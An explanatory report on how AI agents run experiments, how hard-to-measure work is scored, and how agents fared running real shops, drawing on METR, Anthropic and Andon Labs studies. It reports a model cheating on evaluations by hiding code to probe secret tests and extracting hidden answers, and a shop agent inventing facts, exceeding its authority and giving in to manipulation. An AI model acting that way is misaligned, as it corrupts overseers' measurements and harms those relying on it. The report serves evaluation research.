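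With a bigger budget, an agent tests more variables, but usually not in controlled experiments. Multiplying the budget by 125 raised the share of fully correct answers from 17% to 78%, but even then the agent ran a controlled experiment in only 15% of its attempts. At the small budget, 90% of its errors came from never testing a variable, while at the large budget, 81% came from testing a variable without holding the others fixed.

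Across all models, Liu and colleagues trace 94.5% of errors to the design of experiments rather than to reasoning about the results. That figure overstates how well the models reason, because they assign each error to the earliest step that went wrong. If an agent never tests a variable, that counts as a design error, and the agent has no result to misinterpret. The 14 correct answers out of 15 are more direct evidence that a model can reason well from good data.

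The best model, GPT-6 Astra, had neither problem. It ran controlled experiments without being told to and found the exact set of causes every time. A simple statistical procedure, which screens the variables and then runs one controlled test on each, was right in 299 of 300 trials at the standard budget. So the task is easy for anyone who knows and applies this method.

*ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test that simulates failing systems, such as greenhouses and data centres, each with about 25 controls. An agent has 15 experiments to find out what is wrong and recommend a repair. To pass, it must explain the cause, and its repair must achieve at least 90% of the improvement from the best repair the researchers' search found. Averaged over three runs, GPT-6 Astra passed on 43% of the systems, GPT-6.1 Sol on 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 on 17%.

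Chen and colleagues also recorded how far each investigation got. These figures come from each model's first run on 54 systems:

| Step the agent reached | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed a control that mattered, on its own | 94% | 91% | 59% | 57% |
| Changed it in the helpful direction | 89% | 87% | 44% | 54% |
| Tried a repair that worked | 50% | 44% | 39% | 6% |
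| Recommended a repair that worked | 50% | 50% | 39% | 2% |
| Also explained the cause | 41% | 43% | 17% | 2% |

Agents that tried a working repair recommended it 95% of the time, so they mostly recognised when a repair had worked. The two GPT-6 models usually fell short because their repairs needed a second control or a different setting. No model repaired more than 6% of the systems with two independent causes, where fixing one cause removes only part of the loss.

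Gemini 3.1 Pro did far better when Chen and colleagues told it what to find out, getting up to 90% right in a companion test with specific causal questions and decisions. But the ability to work out what to find out doesn't always go with the ability to answer specific questions, since GPT-6 Astra never got above 77% on that test.

Single runs are unreliable here too. GPT-6.1 Sol was run three times on the same set of systems and passed on 43%, 22% and 31% of them. A fixed procedure that ranks the controls by their correlation with the outcome and then tests them found working repairs for 51% of systems, compared with 53% for GPT-6 Astra. The procedure had the advantage of keeping all its data in memory, while the agents saw only their latest result and their own notes.

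In some experiments, agents also see only part of the result. In *CausalGame* (2026), by Chen, Chen and colleagues, agents design drones and see the damage only on those that survive. In one set of scenarios, a working antenna helps the enemy detect the drone, so most survivors have broken antennas. Strengthening the antenna lowers the survival rate, though it seems a sensible response to the damage. The best of 30 models, Claude Opus 4.5, got 68.0% of its drones through, compared with 78–85% for the best possible designs. Only 5–7% of runs earned credit for causal reasoning in their written explanations.

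Agents in this test often abandoned good designs they had already found, perhaps partly because their samples were small. They had 200 drones to test in up to ten batches. In a batch of 20, chance typically moves the survival rate by about ten percentage points. By the formula above, telling an 80% design from a 68% design would take about 206 drones of each. Trial and error therefore could not reliably find the best design, and an agent would have to work out the mechanism from the damage records.

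Agents may also claim causal links too readily. *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* (Deb, Shah and Krishnan, 2026) gave agents a single score combining how many causal links they found and how many of the links they claimed were real. A classical statistical method scored 42.7%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 31.7% and GPT-5.4 scored 22.9%, slightly below random guessing at 23.6%. The language models claimed too many links, while the classical method claimed too few. Deb and colleagues say the benchmark still needs calibrating, so the exact scores matter less than this pattern.

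### Are people any better?

In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) gave adults and six AI models the same puzzle. It has four objects, some of which can switch on a machine. Under an OR rule, any one of those objects is enough, and under an AND rule, all of those objects must be present. Participants tried whatever combinations they liked, then identified those objects and the rule.

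Under the OR rule, 48 of 51 adults got everything right, and GPT-5 did so in all 24 attempts. Under the AND rule, 34 of 51 adults (67%) succeeded, and GPT-5 succeeded in 22 of 24 attempts (92%). Successful adults and successful GPT-5 runs needed about the same number of tests, 11.2 and 10.4. The other five models did worse than the adults under the AND rule, with between 1 and 15 successes out of 24.

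The paper concludes that even strong models generally trail the top humans, but those people were chosen because they had perfect scores. GPT-5, a model from 2025, does better than the adults as a whole, which is a fairer comparison. The machine always responds immediately and in the same way, so the test involves none of the four obstacles in METR's network.

Choosing the tests helped people only when they saw the results of the tests they chose. Under the AND rule, 69% of those who ran their own tests identified the right objects, compared with 45% of those who watched someone else's tests. A third group proposed tests but saw the results of someone else's tests, and only 12% succeeded.

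Even experts can misjudge how their tools affect real work. In a 2025 trial, METR had 16 experienced developers do 246 real tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and randomly chose for each task whether they could use AI. The developers expected AI to shorten their work by 24% and afterwards believed it had shortened it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI.

A developer does each task only once, with or without AI, so nobody can observe the difference directly. The developers had to estimate how long the work would otherwise have taken, and their estimates were wrong. METR measured the difference by randomly assigning tasks to be done with or without AI, which made the comparison fair.

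METR repeated the study with newer tools, and its *Progress Report* (2026) says the new data suggest that recent models do speed developers up materially. But the size of the effect is hard to estimate. Some developers declined to take part, or withheld certain tasks, because they expected AI to speed up that work. For example, if AI halved the time for half of all tasks and made no difference to the rest, but developers withheld every task that AI sped up, the study would find no effect. METR therefore thinks the true speedup was probably larger than the raw data suggest.

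Many developers had also begun running agents on several tasks at once. If a developer finishes two one-hour tasks in the same hour, each still takes an hour, although the developer has done twice as much work. METR now considers this kind of trial unreliable for measuring the speedup and is changing its design.

### What helps, and when a live system gets in the way

Agents run controlled experiments more often when someone else makes part of the decision for them. When Liu and colleagues limited how much data an agent could buy at once, which in effect set its sample size, the share of attempts with a controlled experiment rose from 22% to 73%, and the share with fully correct answers rose from 21% to 64%. Five-step written instructions also got three models to run controlled experiments, which they had never done unprompted. Their accuracy reached 87%, 73% and 40%, compared with 100% for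 GPT-6 Astra.

In METR's network, the agent could apply a change to a random half of the computers. Both halves would get the same morning traffic. But if a failure on a changed computer spreads to the unchanged ones, both halves slow down and comparing them doesn't reveal the harm. The agent could instead switch the change on and off for the whole network at random times. That works only if the effects appear and fade quickly, so it would miss a slow memory leak.

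Repeated runs reduce random variation but don't correct a biased comparison. If a slow server would have recovered anyway, an agent that restarts it a thousand times will get a precise estimate of an improvement the restarts didn't cause.

A timestamped log of every change helps when effects are delayed, because an agent that can read it can look back beyond its most recent action. When Chen and colleagues gave agents the full history in ACED instead of only their notes, GPT-6 Astra's pass rate rose from 41% to 56%, though GPT-6.1 Sol's didn't change. The order of events in a log narrows down the possible causes but doesn't prove that any of them is responsible.

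An agent can also learn from records of past incidents which measurements are normally erratic. Huang and colleagues built software that extracts such lessons from earlier diagnoses, and average accuracy across four models rose from 36.1% to 59.0%. About three quarters of the gain came from the lessons. But the software needs someone to report the true cause after each incident, and on many systems nobody finds it.

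Researchers can avoid some of the noise of live systems by replaying recordings of them. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026) does this for 754 cases, so different agents investigate the same incident. But a recording can't show how the system would have responded to a repair that nobody tried.

On a live system, the comparison may be unacceptable. During an outage, no company would leave half its customers without service to check whether a repair works, and few would bring the fault back afterwards to confirm the cause. Engineers may restart several components at once because that restores service sooner, even though it destroys the evidence of which one was at fault. Some systems can't be split into two groups because only one exists. Others produce too few events, like the network where comparing two recovery procedures would take 21 months of cascades. In such cases an agent can at least say how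 unsure it is about the cause.

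## What happens when success cannot be measured automatically?

An agent may know exactly what its actions caused and still be unable to tell whether the result is good. A scoring program has a similar problem because it checks only what someone thought to test. Figures from METR (2026) imply that when five AI models from 2024 and 2025 attempted real programming work, about 58% of attempts passed the tests, but maintainers would have accepted only about 23%. The maintainers also rejected a third of the code written by human programmers, so their own inconsistency explains part of the gap.

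### Four kinds of unmeasurable success

**The tests miss some requirements.** Suppose an agent writes a function that converts dates, and the tests try it on 20 dates. The function can convert all 20 correctly and still be no use to the project because it has no instructions. Better tests help up to a point, since a program can check that the instructions exist, but not that a newcomer would understand them.

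Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that the tests in open-source projects are often written to check one particular change, so they may reject a correct solution that works differently. Even an answer key can be wrong. About 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice test that was once the standard measure of a model's general knowledge, contain errors. Lee concludes that no model can score much above 93% on it without cheating.

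**Quality depends on expert judgement.** An experienced editor can tell whether an explanation is clear, but can't write a rule for a program to apply to every explanation. Success can therefore be measured only when the editor has time to read. If an agent produces 50 drafts in an hour, the editor might review only one.

**The result arrives too late to guide the work.** A company might ask an agent to rewrite its emails to new subscribers so that more of them stay for a second year. A program can count renewals, but only after 12 months. Until then the agent has to rely on an early sign, such as how many people open the emails. An alarming subject line raises that number without giving anyone a reason to stay. Choosing a new research direction is also hard to learn from, because the results arrive late.

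**Experts disagree on what counts as success.** A manager may want a two-page report, while the company's lawyer wants every exception listed. Asking more experts won't settle this because they want different things, so someone has to decide whose wishes count. Lee adds that people's performance on such work is also hard to judge, so a poor measure of agents may be no worse than those companies already use for their staff.

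### Working without a check

An agent gains from trying again only if it can recognise a correct result. Without a test it has to rely on its own opinion, which may be poor. Suppose 40% of its attempts are right. It approves 95% of the correct ones and 50% of the wrong ones, and submits the first attempt it approves. The probability that the submitted work is right is

P(right | approved) = (0.4 × 0.95) / (0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.5) ≈ 0.56

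This agent stops after its first attempt 68% of the time, and in 44% of those cases the work is wrong. Giving it more time wouldn't help, because it stops as soon as it rates its work as good enough. This affects people who use agents at work. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, which describes OpenAI's internal data, reports that assignments that look complete can contain mistakes that take people substantial work to correct.

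The agent can also aim for something it can measure, such as the number of opened emails, but choosing the option that scores highest also selects for errors in the measure. Suppose a draft's score is its true quality plus an unrelated error, and both are normally distributed with the same spread. If an agent writes many drafts and picks the one with the highest score, on average only half of that draft's lead over the others comes from better quality.

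That calculation assumes that the errors are accidental. An agent may also find out how the measure works and raise its score without doing the task better. In its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. On one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the secret tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's abilities depended heavily on how it counted these runs.

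METR's automatic scores therefore need some human judgement. METR says that language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, and several people review them before the scores become final. METR also thinks the wording of an evaluation's instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating rate could change with different instructions.

### Code that passes its tests

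Researchers can test how much the scoring method matters by scoring the same work in two ways. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects, stdlib-js and hypothesis. Each task had taken the projects' maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours, with an average of 1.3 hours.

For the automatic score, METR ran the tests the original human programmer had written, which the agent never saw. For the holistic score, METR's researchers read the agent's work and asked whether the project could merge it into its official code without substantial further work.

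The agent passed the tests 38% of the time (±19 percentage points), which is about what its time horizon predicts. For an agent with a 59-minute horizon, METR's curve with a typical slope gives a 44% success rate on a 1.3-hour task. So by automatic scoring, these real tasks were no harder than METR's artificial ones.

METR then reviewed 15 of the attempts by hand and found none that the projects could have merged without changes. The table shows the share of attempts with each kind of problem.

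| Problem | 11 attempts that failed the tests | 4 attempts that passed the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Major parts of the work not adequately tested | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below the project's standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems, such as code that is hard to read | 64% | 50% |

Every attempt had at least three of these five problems. Apart from faults in the core function, the problems were about as common in attempts that passed the tests as in those that failed. In one of the four passing attempts, METR found a fault in the core function that the tests had missed.

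Tests can't measure everything that matters about code. In one task, an agent had to write a function that cuts a piece out of a text and treats a compound emoji, such as a family of four, as a single character. The maintainer's 26 tests cover cases such as empty texts and positions counted backwards from the end, but they don't cover two differences between the agent's function and the maintainer's. The maintainer's function steps through the text and stops once it has the piece, while the agent's function first lists every boundary between characters. The agent's function also checks that each input has the right type, which the maintainer's does not. These checks could be a sensible precaution or clutter, depending on the project's conventions.

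Four passing attempts is a very small sample. Even if half of all such attempts were mergeable, METR would have had a 6% chance of finding none among four. Classifying each attempt as mergeable or not also doesn't show how much of the work was done. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make a passing attempt mergeable, about a third of the time the whole task had taken. Across all 15 attempts, the average estimate was 42 minutes.

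If those figures are right, a rejected attempt could still save time. But they are rough estimates made by METR's researchers, not by the maintainers. The tasks also came from METR's 2025 trial, in which AI slowed experienced developers down, so any saving was evidently hard to achieve in practice. METR suspects that the extra work of bringing AI's code up to standard partly explains the slowdown.

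Both projects have hundreds of contributors and need strict standards to stay manageable, so a small company or someone writing a script for their own use would probably accept more of the agent's work. METR also picked tasks for which people had written good tests, and such tasks are probably better specified than most.

### What the maintainers would accept

In its 2026 study, METR had four maintainers from three projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) review 296 patches, or proposed code changes, written by AI models. The patches were for 95 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. The benchmark's tests come from the original human solution to each problem. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

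The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each patch. METR paid them by the hour, with a bonus if their peers rated the reviews highly. It also mixed in 47 human patches that the projects had already merged. These human controls show how often the maintainers rejected work that their own project had once accepted.

The maintainers accepted 68% of the human patches. METR treats this as the highest rate anyone could expect and divides each model's acceptance rate by it. For example, if maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, the adjusted rate is 50%. On average, the models' acceptance rates were 34.9 percentage points below their test results before the adjustment and 24.2 points below after it. The averages in the first row of this table follow from those two gaps together.

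| Patches | Passed the tests | Accepted by maintainers | Accepted, after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, average of five models | 58% | 23% | 33% |
| Human, merged in the past | 100% | 68% | 100% |

METR counted every patch that failed the tests as rejected. To check whether this was fair, it had maintainers review 31 failed patches covering 27 problems. The tests had rejected a valid patch for only one of those problems, so overly strict tests, which OpenAI had worried about, had little effect here.

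In other respects METR was generous to the models. It removed debugging files they had left behind and asked the maintainers to ignore missing tests, the one fault that all four passing attempts had shared in the 2025 study. The changes were also much smaller, with human versions averaging about 17 lines, compared with more than 500 in the earlier study. These differences probably help explain why maintainers accepted about four in ten of the AI patches that passed the tests, while METR's researchers had accepted none in the 2025 study.

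Maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some patches passed the tests but had bugs or did not solve the problem. Others solved it but broke something else. Many had poor code quality, such as wordy code or disregard for the project's conventions.

The mix of reasons for rejection varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more patches that passed without properly solving the problem. Claude Opus 4 got hardly any more patches accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but its failures were much milder because many patches that would once have failed the tests now had only poor code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on code quality. GPT-5 was much weaker on code quality than Anthropic's models.

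The newest models in the study date from the second half of 2025. FrontierCode 2.0, which the coding company Cognition launched in October 2026, also grades an AI's changes by whether a project's maintainer would merge them. In November, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 49.1%, the highest in its comparison. The gap between that score and METR's 23% doesn't measure progress, because the two tests used different problems and grading methods.

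### Taste and missing context

The maintainers' rejections of the models' patches may partly reflect personal taste, because they also turned down about a third of the human patches that their own projects had merged. On average they rated the human patches as 90% of the way to being mergeable, and they rated about 85% of them at 80% or more. They mostly recognised the work as good and differed over the last details, but a yes-or-no verdict turns a small difference of opinion into a rejection.

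But the maintainers' taste would affect human and AI patches alike, since they didn't know which was which. They accepted 68% of the human patches and about 39% of the AI patches that had passed the same tests. Because there were only 47 human patches, the true acceptance rate for human patches could be from 54% to 80%, and METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. Even at 54%, the models' adjusted acceptance rate would be about 16 points below their test results.

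METR's adjustment also assumes that maintainers sometimes reject good patches but never accept bad ones. On that assumption, about 58% of the AI patches that passed the tests were as good as merged human work. If maintainers also accept one bad patch in ten, the figure drops to about 51%. A fair summary is that maintainers had sound reasons to refuse somewhat under half of the patches that passed.

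Some reviewers may have recognised the human patches, which had been part of the projects for years. The maintainers also worked on old versions of the code and without the automatic checks that normally run on every change. The missing checks could have made them more suspicious of every patch, which would lower both acceptance rates.

Missing context is a better defense of the models. A human contributor usually gets comments from a maintainer, revises the patch and submits it again. The 47 human patches had already been through that process, while each model had one attempt and no feedback. People's first drafts would be a fairer control, but METR didn't test those. METR does not call the gap a limit on what the models can do, and expects better instructions to fix many of the quality problems.

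However, the context was often available. In the 2025 study, METR read all 18 task descriptions and judged that none required private knowledge, since both projects hold their discussions in public and document their rules, which the agent could have read.

The contractors who worked on METR's own code also lacked context, but the maintainers gave them an average score of 0.75 out of 1, against 0.43 for o1. The contractors spent more than an hour on each problem, partly because they had to learn about the tools. Four problems are weak evidence, but they suggest that missing context matters less if whoever is doing the work notices it is missing and looks for it.

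The standards may also change. Documentation and tidy formatting help people understand code later, so they might matter less if agents do most of the later work. METR raises this possibility but thinks it somewhat unlikely, because such qualities become more useful as a project grows, whether people or agents maintain it. Maintainers' habits may shift anyway as they see more code written by agents, so they could judge the same patch differently in a few years.

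### Designing evaluations and rating arguments

Code at least has tests for its core function, but Kinniment and colleagues also included work with no tests at all in their November 2026 update for METR. In one experiment, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs. A good evaluation measures something worth knowing and is hard to cheat on. Nobody can be sure a design meets both criteria until someone has built it and run it on several models, so the researchers were partly predicting how each design would turn out.

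Reports of the result seem to conflict. Newsroom America, summarising an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. It also reports that METR calls newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while models from a year earlier were "clearly below the bar".

Both can be true if a design can meet the bar without being useful. A researcher might find a design competent and still see no reason to build it, for instance because an existing evaluation already measures the same thing. The wording about the bar is METR's own, but the claim about usefulness is only a paraphrase. The safer conclusion is that the best designs went from plainly inadequate to roughly acceptable in one year, and that METR's staff had not yet seen one they wanted to use.

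Newsroom America gives no comparable result for evaluations designed by people, which makes the finding hard to interpret. A research group probably discards most of its own staff's ideas too. If METR's researchers would call one in 20 of their colleagues' designs useful, those colleagues would produce ten useless designs in a row 60% of the time, so the same run from a model would be unremarkable.

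In the second experiment, which does have a human comparison, models scored philosophical arguments less well than humans did. METR (2026) probably used the same material in its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, where one of the five tasks was based on a published dataset of rated conceptual arguments.

Scoring an argument, unlike producing one, resembles what an agent must do when it rereads its own draft and decides whether to stop. If models are worse than people at recognising weak arguments, they will also approve their own weak work more often, like the agent that approved half of its wrong attempts. The experiment doesn't test this directly, since a model might judge its own drafts better or worse than other people's arguments.

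Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies AI evaluation, welcomed METR's move towards more creative tasks and was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended ones. But tasks that a program can't mark aren't necessarily harder for agents. According to OpenAI's estimates, reported by TechRadar, agents completed 69% of its researchers' communication tasks and 58% of their analysis tasks between August and October 2026. The estimate was only 43% for tasks that involved building research infrastructure, even though a program can test infrastructure far more easily than a message to colleagues.

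One explanation is that messages are shorter and easier tasks. Another is that people accept small errors in a message, while small errors in infrastructure break it. The estimates don't show which explanation is right, but they are a reason not to treat "hard to measure" and "hard to do" as the same thing.

### Can rubrics and AI judges do the measuring?

A rubric is a list of criteria that a judge scores one at a time. METR used one in its 2025 study, replacing the question "could the project merge this?" with five yes-or-no questions. An agent can learn from the answers what to fix, which it can't learn from a bare rejection. Several judges can also compare their answers to see where they disagree.

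A rubric covers only the problems its writers expected, so it can miss requirements just as a test can. METR acknowledges that its five categories capture the most obvious problems and that an attempt with none of them could still have others. Criteria can also conflict. An agent that adds a paragraph of documentation to satisfy one item may lose a point on another for making the code wordier.

An AI judge is a language model that scores work in place of a person, often with a rubric. It costs little enough to score every draft, and METR has raised the possibility that it could also provide a training signal for work that no program can check. Its usefulness depends on how well its scores match those of experts.

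Simple agreement is a misleading answer. A judge that rejected everything would agree with the maintainers on 61% of the AI patches that passed the tests, because maintainers rejected 61% of them. Researchers often correct for this with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement that two judges would reach by chance, given how often each says yes. Suppose an AI judge also rejects 61% of these patches and agrees with the maintainers 75% of the time. Chance agreement is 0.61² + 0.39², or about 52%, so κ is about 0.47. The judge is less than halfway from guessing to perfect agreement.

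Experts don't fully agree with one another either, which limits how closely any judge can match their ratings. Suppose each expert's rating is a shared view plus an independent personal error, and two experts' ratings correlate at 0.5. A judge whose ratings matched the shared view exactly would still correlate with any single expert at only √0.5, or about 0.71. Averaging several experts' ratings gives a better standard. For k experts whose ratings correlate at r, the shared view accounts for kr/(1 + (k − 1)r) of the variation in their average rating. With r = 0.5, using four experts instead of one raises that share from 50% to 80%.

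The merge study gives a rough idea of how consistently experts judge real work. Maintainers agreed with the project's earlier decision to merge in 68% of cases. Two experts might agree at a different rate on new patches, because all 47 patches in the study had already been accepted once and the second reviewer had less information. Still, the result means an AI judge could disagree with one maintainer on about a third of good patches and be no less reliable than another maintainer.

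There is less evidence on how AI judges compare with experts, and most of it is discouraging. METR's experiment with philosophical arguments in effect tested models as judges, and they did worse than people. In the NanoGPT study, METR also had to correct an AI model's estimates of how long people had worked. In METR's procedure for detecting cheating, people correct the judge's false alarms, so a fallible judge is useful as long as it rarely misses real cheating.

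Unless people check its decisions, such a judge works badly when good work is rare. Suppose ten of 100 evaluation designs are useful, and the judge correctly classifies 90% of the useful designs and 90% of the useless ones. It approves nine useful designs and nine useless ones, so half of the designs it approves are useless. An agent that kept rewriting its designs until the judge approved them would make this worse, because it would also find arguments and phrases that win approval without making the designs more useful.

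How much a good judge can help depends on why success is hard to measure. If the tests miss a requirement such as readable code, a judge can look for it. If the work calls for expert judgement, a judge can use a few expert opinions to assess many drafts, and people can check a sample. A judge can only predict which subscribers will renew next year, and the company has to wait a year to compare that prediction with the count. It would need many such predictions to learn whether the judge predicts renewals any better than the number of opened emails does. When the manager and the lawyer want different reports, a judge that averages their marks will favour a report of middling length that may suit neither.

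## How do agents perform on real work that combines these features?

Agents have run real shops since 2025, often at a loss, but many of their costliest errors had little to do with the four features. Agents' results on tests of paid work vary widely from test to test. In February 2026, the best agent matched or beat professionals on 74% of the tasks in GDPval, which is mostly office work. The best agent on the Remote Labor Index, which uses freelance projects, produced acceptable work 4% of the time. Irreversible actions, scarce resources and unclear causes explain almost none of that gap, because neither test includes them.

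### How the features compound

Suppose an agent runs an online shop with 2,000 regular customers and wants to know whether a new email sells more than the old one. The old email gets orders from 10% of recipients, and the new one would get them from 12%. By the formula for comparing two success rates, the agent needs about 3,830 recipients for each email, so the test would take nearly four times as many customers as the shop has. If the agent sends each email to half of its customers, it has only a 30% chance of detecting the improvement.

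The agent could send the test four times, but if 1% of recipients unsubscribe for good after each email, the shop would lose about 80 people. The agent may not notice, especially if it tracks only the share of emails that people open. The people who leave probably seldom opened the emails, so that share might rise from 40% to 42% as they go.

Unclear causes and scarce resources do more harm together than the sum of their separate effects. If every trial gives a clear result, an agent needs few trials, so a small budget hardly matters. If results are noisy, an agent with an unlimited budget can repeat trials to average out the noise, but one with a small budget may never learn which action works.

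The effects of irreversible actions and unmeasurable success overlap instead, so together they do less harm than the sum of their separate harms. In the earlier model of a task with 100 steps and a 1% error rate per step, the agent repairs an error only if it notices the error and can undo it. If it notices 95% of its errors and can undo 95% of those, it succeeds 91% of the time. If either share drops to 50%, the agent succeeds 59% of the time, and if both do, it succeeds 47% of the time. The second difficulty lowers the success rate by 12 percentage points instead of 32 because an error the agent doesn't notice goes unrepaired even if it could be undone.

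### Claude's first month as a shopkeeper

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes an experiment with Andon Labs in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in spring 2025. The shop was a small fridge with baskets on top and an iPad for payment. The agent, which the staff called Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices, ordered from wholesalers and dealt with customers on Slack. It kept notes on its cash and stock because the shop's full history would not have fitted in its context window. Andon Labs' employees stocked the fridge for an hourly fee. They also played the wholesalers, without telling the agent.

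The shop had three of the four features. Its cash could run out, the agent could not easily reverse a sale made at a bad price, and sales depended on office crazes as well as prices. Success was easier to measure than in most jobs because the agent was told to make a profit.

The shop made a loss. Its value fell most sharply when Claudius bought a lot of metal cubes and sold them for less than it had paid. An employee had asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, and others then wanted one. The table sorts this and the other main errors by cause. The sorting is a judgement, because Anthropic didn't design the shop to test the four features.

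| Error | Feature at work | Other cause |
|---|---|---|
| Sold metal cubes below cost | Consumable resources: each sale used up cash | Quoted prices without looking up the cost |
| Raised a price because of high demand only once, from $2.50 to $2.95 for a citrus fruit | Possibly ambiguous causation: goods may sell out because they are cheap or because they are in fashion | Possibly a reluctance to charge customers more |
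| Charged $3.00 for Coke Zero next to a fridge where staff could take it for free | None: a customer explained the problem | Did not act on what it had learned |
| Passed up $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a soft drink that costs $15 online | None | Missed an obvious profit |
| Told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist | Irreversible actions, if a payment had gone astray | Made up a fact |
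| Handed out discount codes and free goods, including a tungsten cube | Consumable resources: each gift used up stock | Gave in to customers |

These features mostly explain why the errors lost money, not why Claudius made them. To profit from the Irn-Bru offer, Claudius only had to subtract $15 from $100 and order the drink, which required no experiment and hardly any capital. It could also have looked up the cost of a metal cube before quoting a price. In a test where money didn't run out, the same carelessness would have done no damage.

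Giving in to customers is closer to another of METR's 16 factors, opponents who exploit an agent's weaknesses. Anthropic's staff began trying to make Claudius misbehave as soon as they could talk to it. Claudius refused to order harmful items, but it gave a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who were about 99% of its customers. On a drink bought for $2.00 and priced at $2.50, that discount turns a 50-cent profit into a loss of about 12 cents. When an employee pointed out the problem, Claudius announced that it would end the discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

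The strangest episode doesn't fit any of these features. On 31 March, Claudius invented a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who didn't exist, and the next morning it promised to deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic doesn't know what caused this.

Claudius did some things well. It quickly found two suppliers of Dutch products when someone asked for a brand of chocolate milk. It also took up a customer's suggestion to sell special items by advance order. Advance orders help when cash is scarce and demand is uncertain, because they show what people want before the shop pays for the stock.

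### Better tools and a lenient boss

The follow-up, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), covers a second phase with newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and then Sonnet 4.5. The business expanded to machines in San Francisco, New York and London, and weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. But Anthropic wrote in December 2025 that the business could not yet reliably make a profit on even its most popular items.

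Several of the new tools addressed specific weaknesses. Claudius could now always see what it had paid for its stock. It could also collect a customer's money before placing an order, which removed the risk of buying something nobody then paid for. Anthropic also made it check prices and delivery times before answering a request. Its quotes became higher and its delivery estimates longer, but both were more realistic. Because Claudius still couldn't make payments itself, a person could stop each purchase.

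Anthropic also added a second agent, called Seymour Cash, as chief executive to impose some discipline. Discounts fell by about 80% and free gifts by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both meant giving up all the revenue from a sale. The chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. It would have looked very successful if judged only by the number of discounts. Anthropic suspects that the business may have become profitable despite the chief executive, and notes that this agent ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots.

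Anthropic believes the enforced checks were among the most useful changes. That is plausible, since selling below cost had been an expensive error and the checks addressed it directly. But the cause of the improvement is unclear, because the model, the tools and the instructions all changed over the same months, the staff grew tired of pressing for discounts, and Anthropic had no second shop in which only one of these things changed.

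The agents also made new kinds of errors. The two agents were ready to fix the price of 400 pounds of onions months in advance, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. After a report of shoplifting, Claudius offered an employee $10 an hour to be its security officer, although this was below California's minimum wage and it had no authority to hire anyone. It also accepted one employee's unsupported word about how a whole department had voted, and announced that a man named Mihir was the new chief executive. These mistakes came from not checking the law, the limits of the job, or what people said, and not from scarce money or unclear causes. The onion contract could have become irreversible if nobody had stepped in before the parties signed.

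Anthropic also let reporters at the Wall Street Journal test the set-ups from both phases. According to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026), the reporters talked the agent into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and the rest of its stock. They were trying to make the agent fail, so this is better evidence of how an agent handles manipulation than of how it would perform in ordinary trade.

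### A shop and a café

Andon Labs has since given agents larger businesses to run. According to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), the company rented a shop in San Francisco for three years at $7,500 a month and gave Luna, an agent that runs on Claude, $100,000 and a credit card. Luna also manages two human employees. Accounting Today's early report, *An AI agent takes over a store and orders too many candles*, gave a loss of around $13,000. Luna calculated that the shop needs to take in about $500 a day to cover its monthly expenses, and rent alone is roughly $250 a day. In September, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relayed a visitor's account that the shop had no customers and was still losing money fast.

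It is hard to tell how much of that loss Luna caused. Slow sales could be due to the goods, the prices or the location, and results from a single shop aren't enough to separate these causes. New shops run by people often lose money at first too, and nobody has run the same shop with a human manager for comparison.

Some causes are much clearer at Andon Labs' café in Stockholm. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's account of how Mona, the agent in charge, ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. Mona then suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven, until the staff pointed out that they would probably explode. Mona also bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. One question to a barista would have prevented either order, so the agent didn't waste this money by misjudging how much to spend on learning.

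PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) gives a more favourable view of the café's first two weeks. The agent also handled hiring, which has more lasting consequences than ordering eggs. Fortune (2026) reports that it advertised for a barista, read the applications, interviewed candidates by phone and made job offers.

### Two tests of paid work

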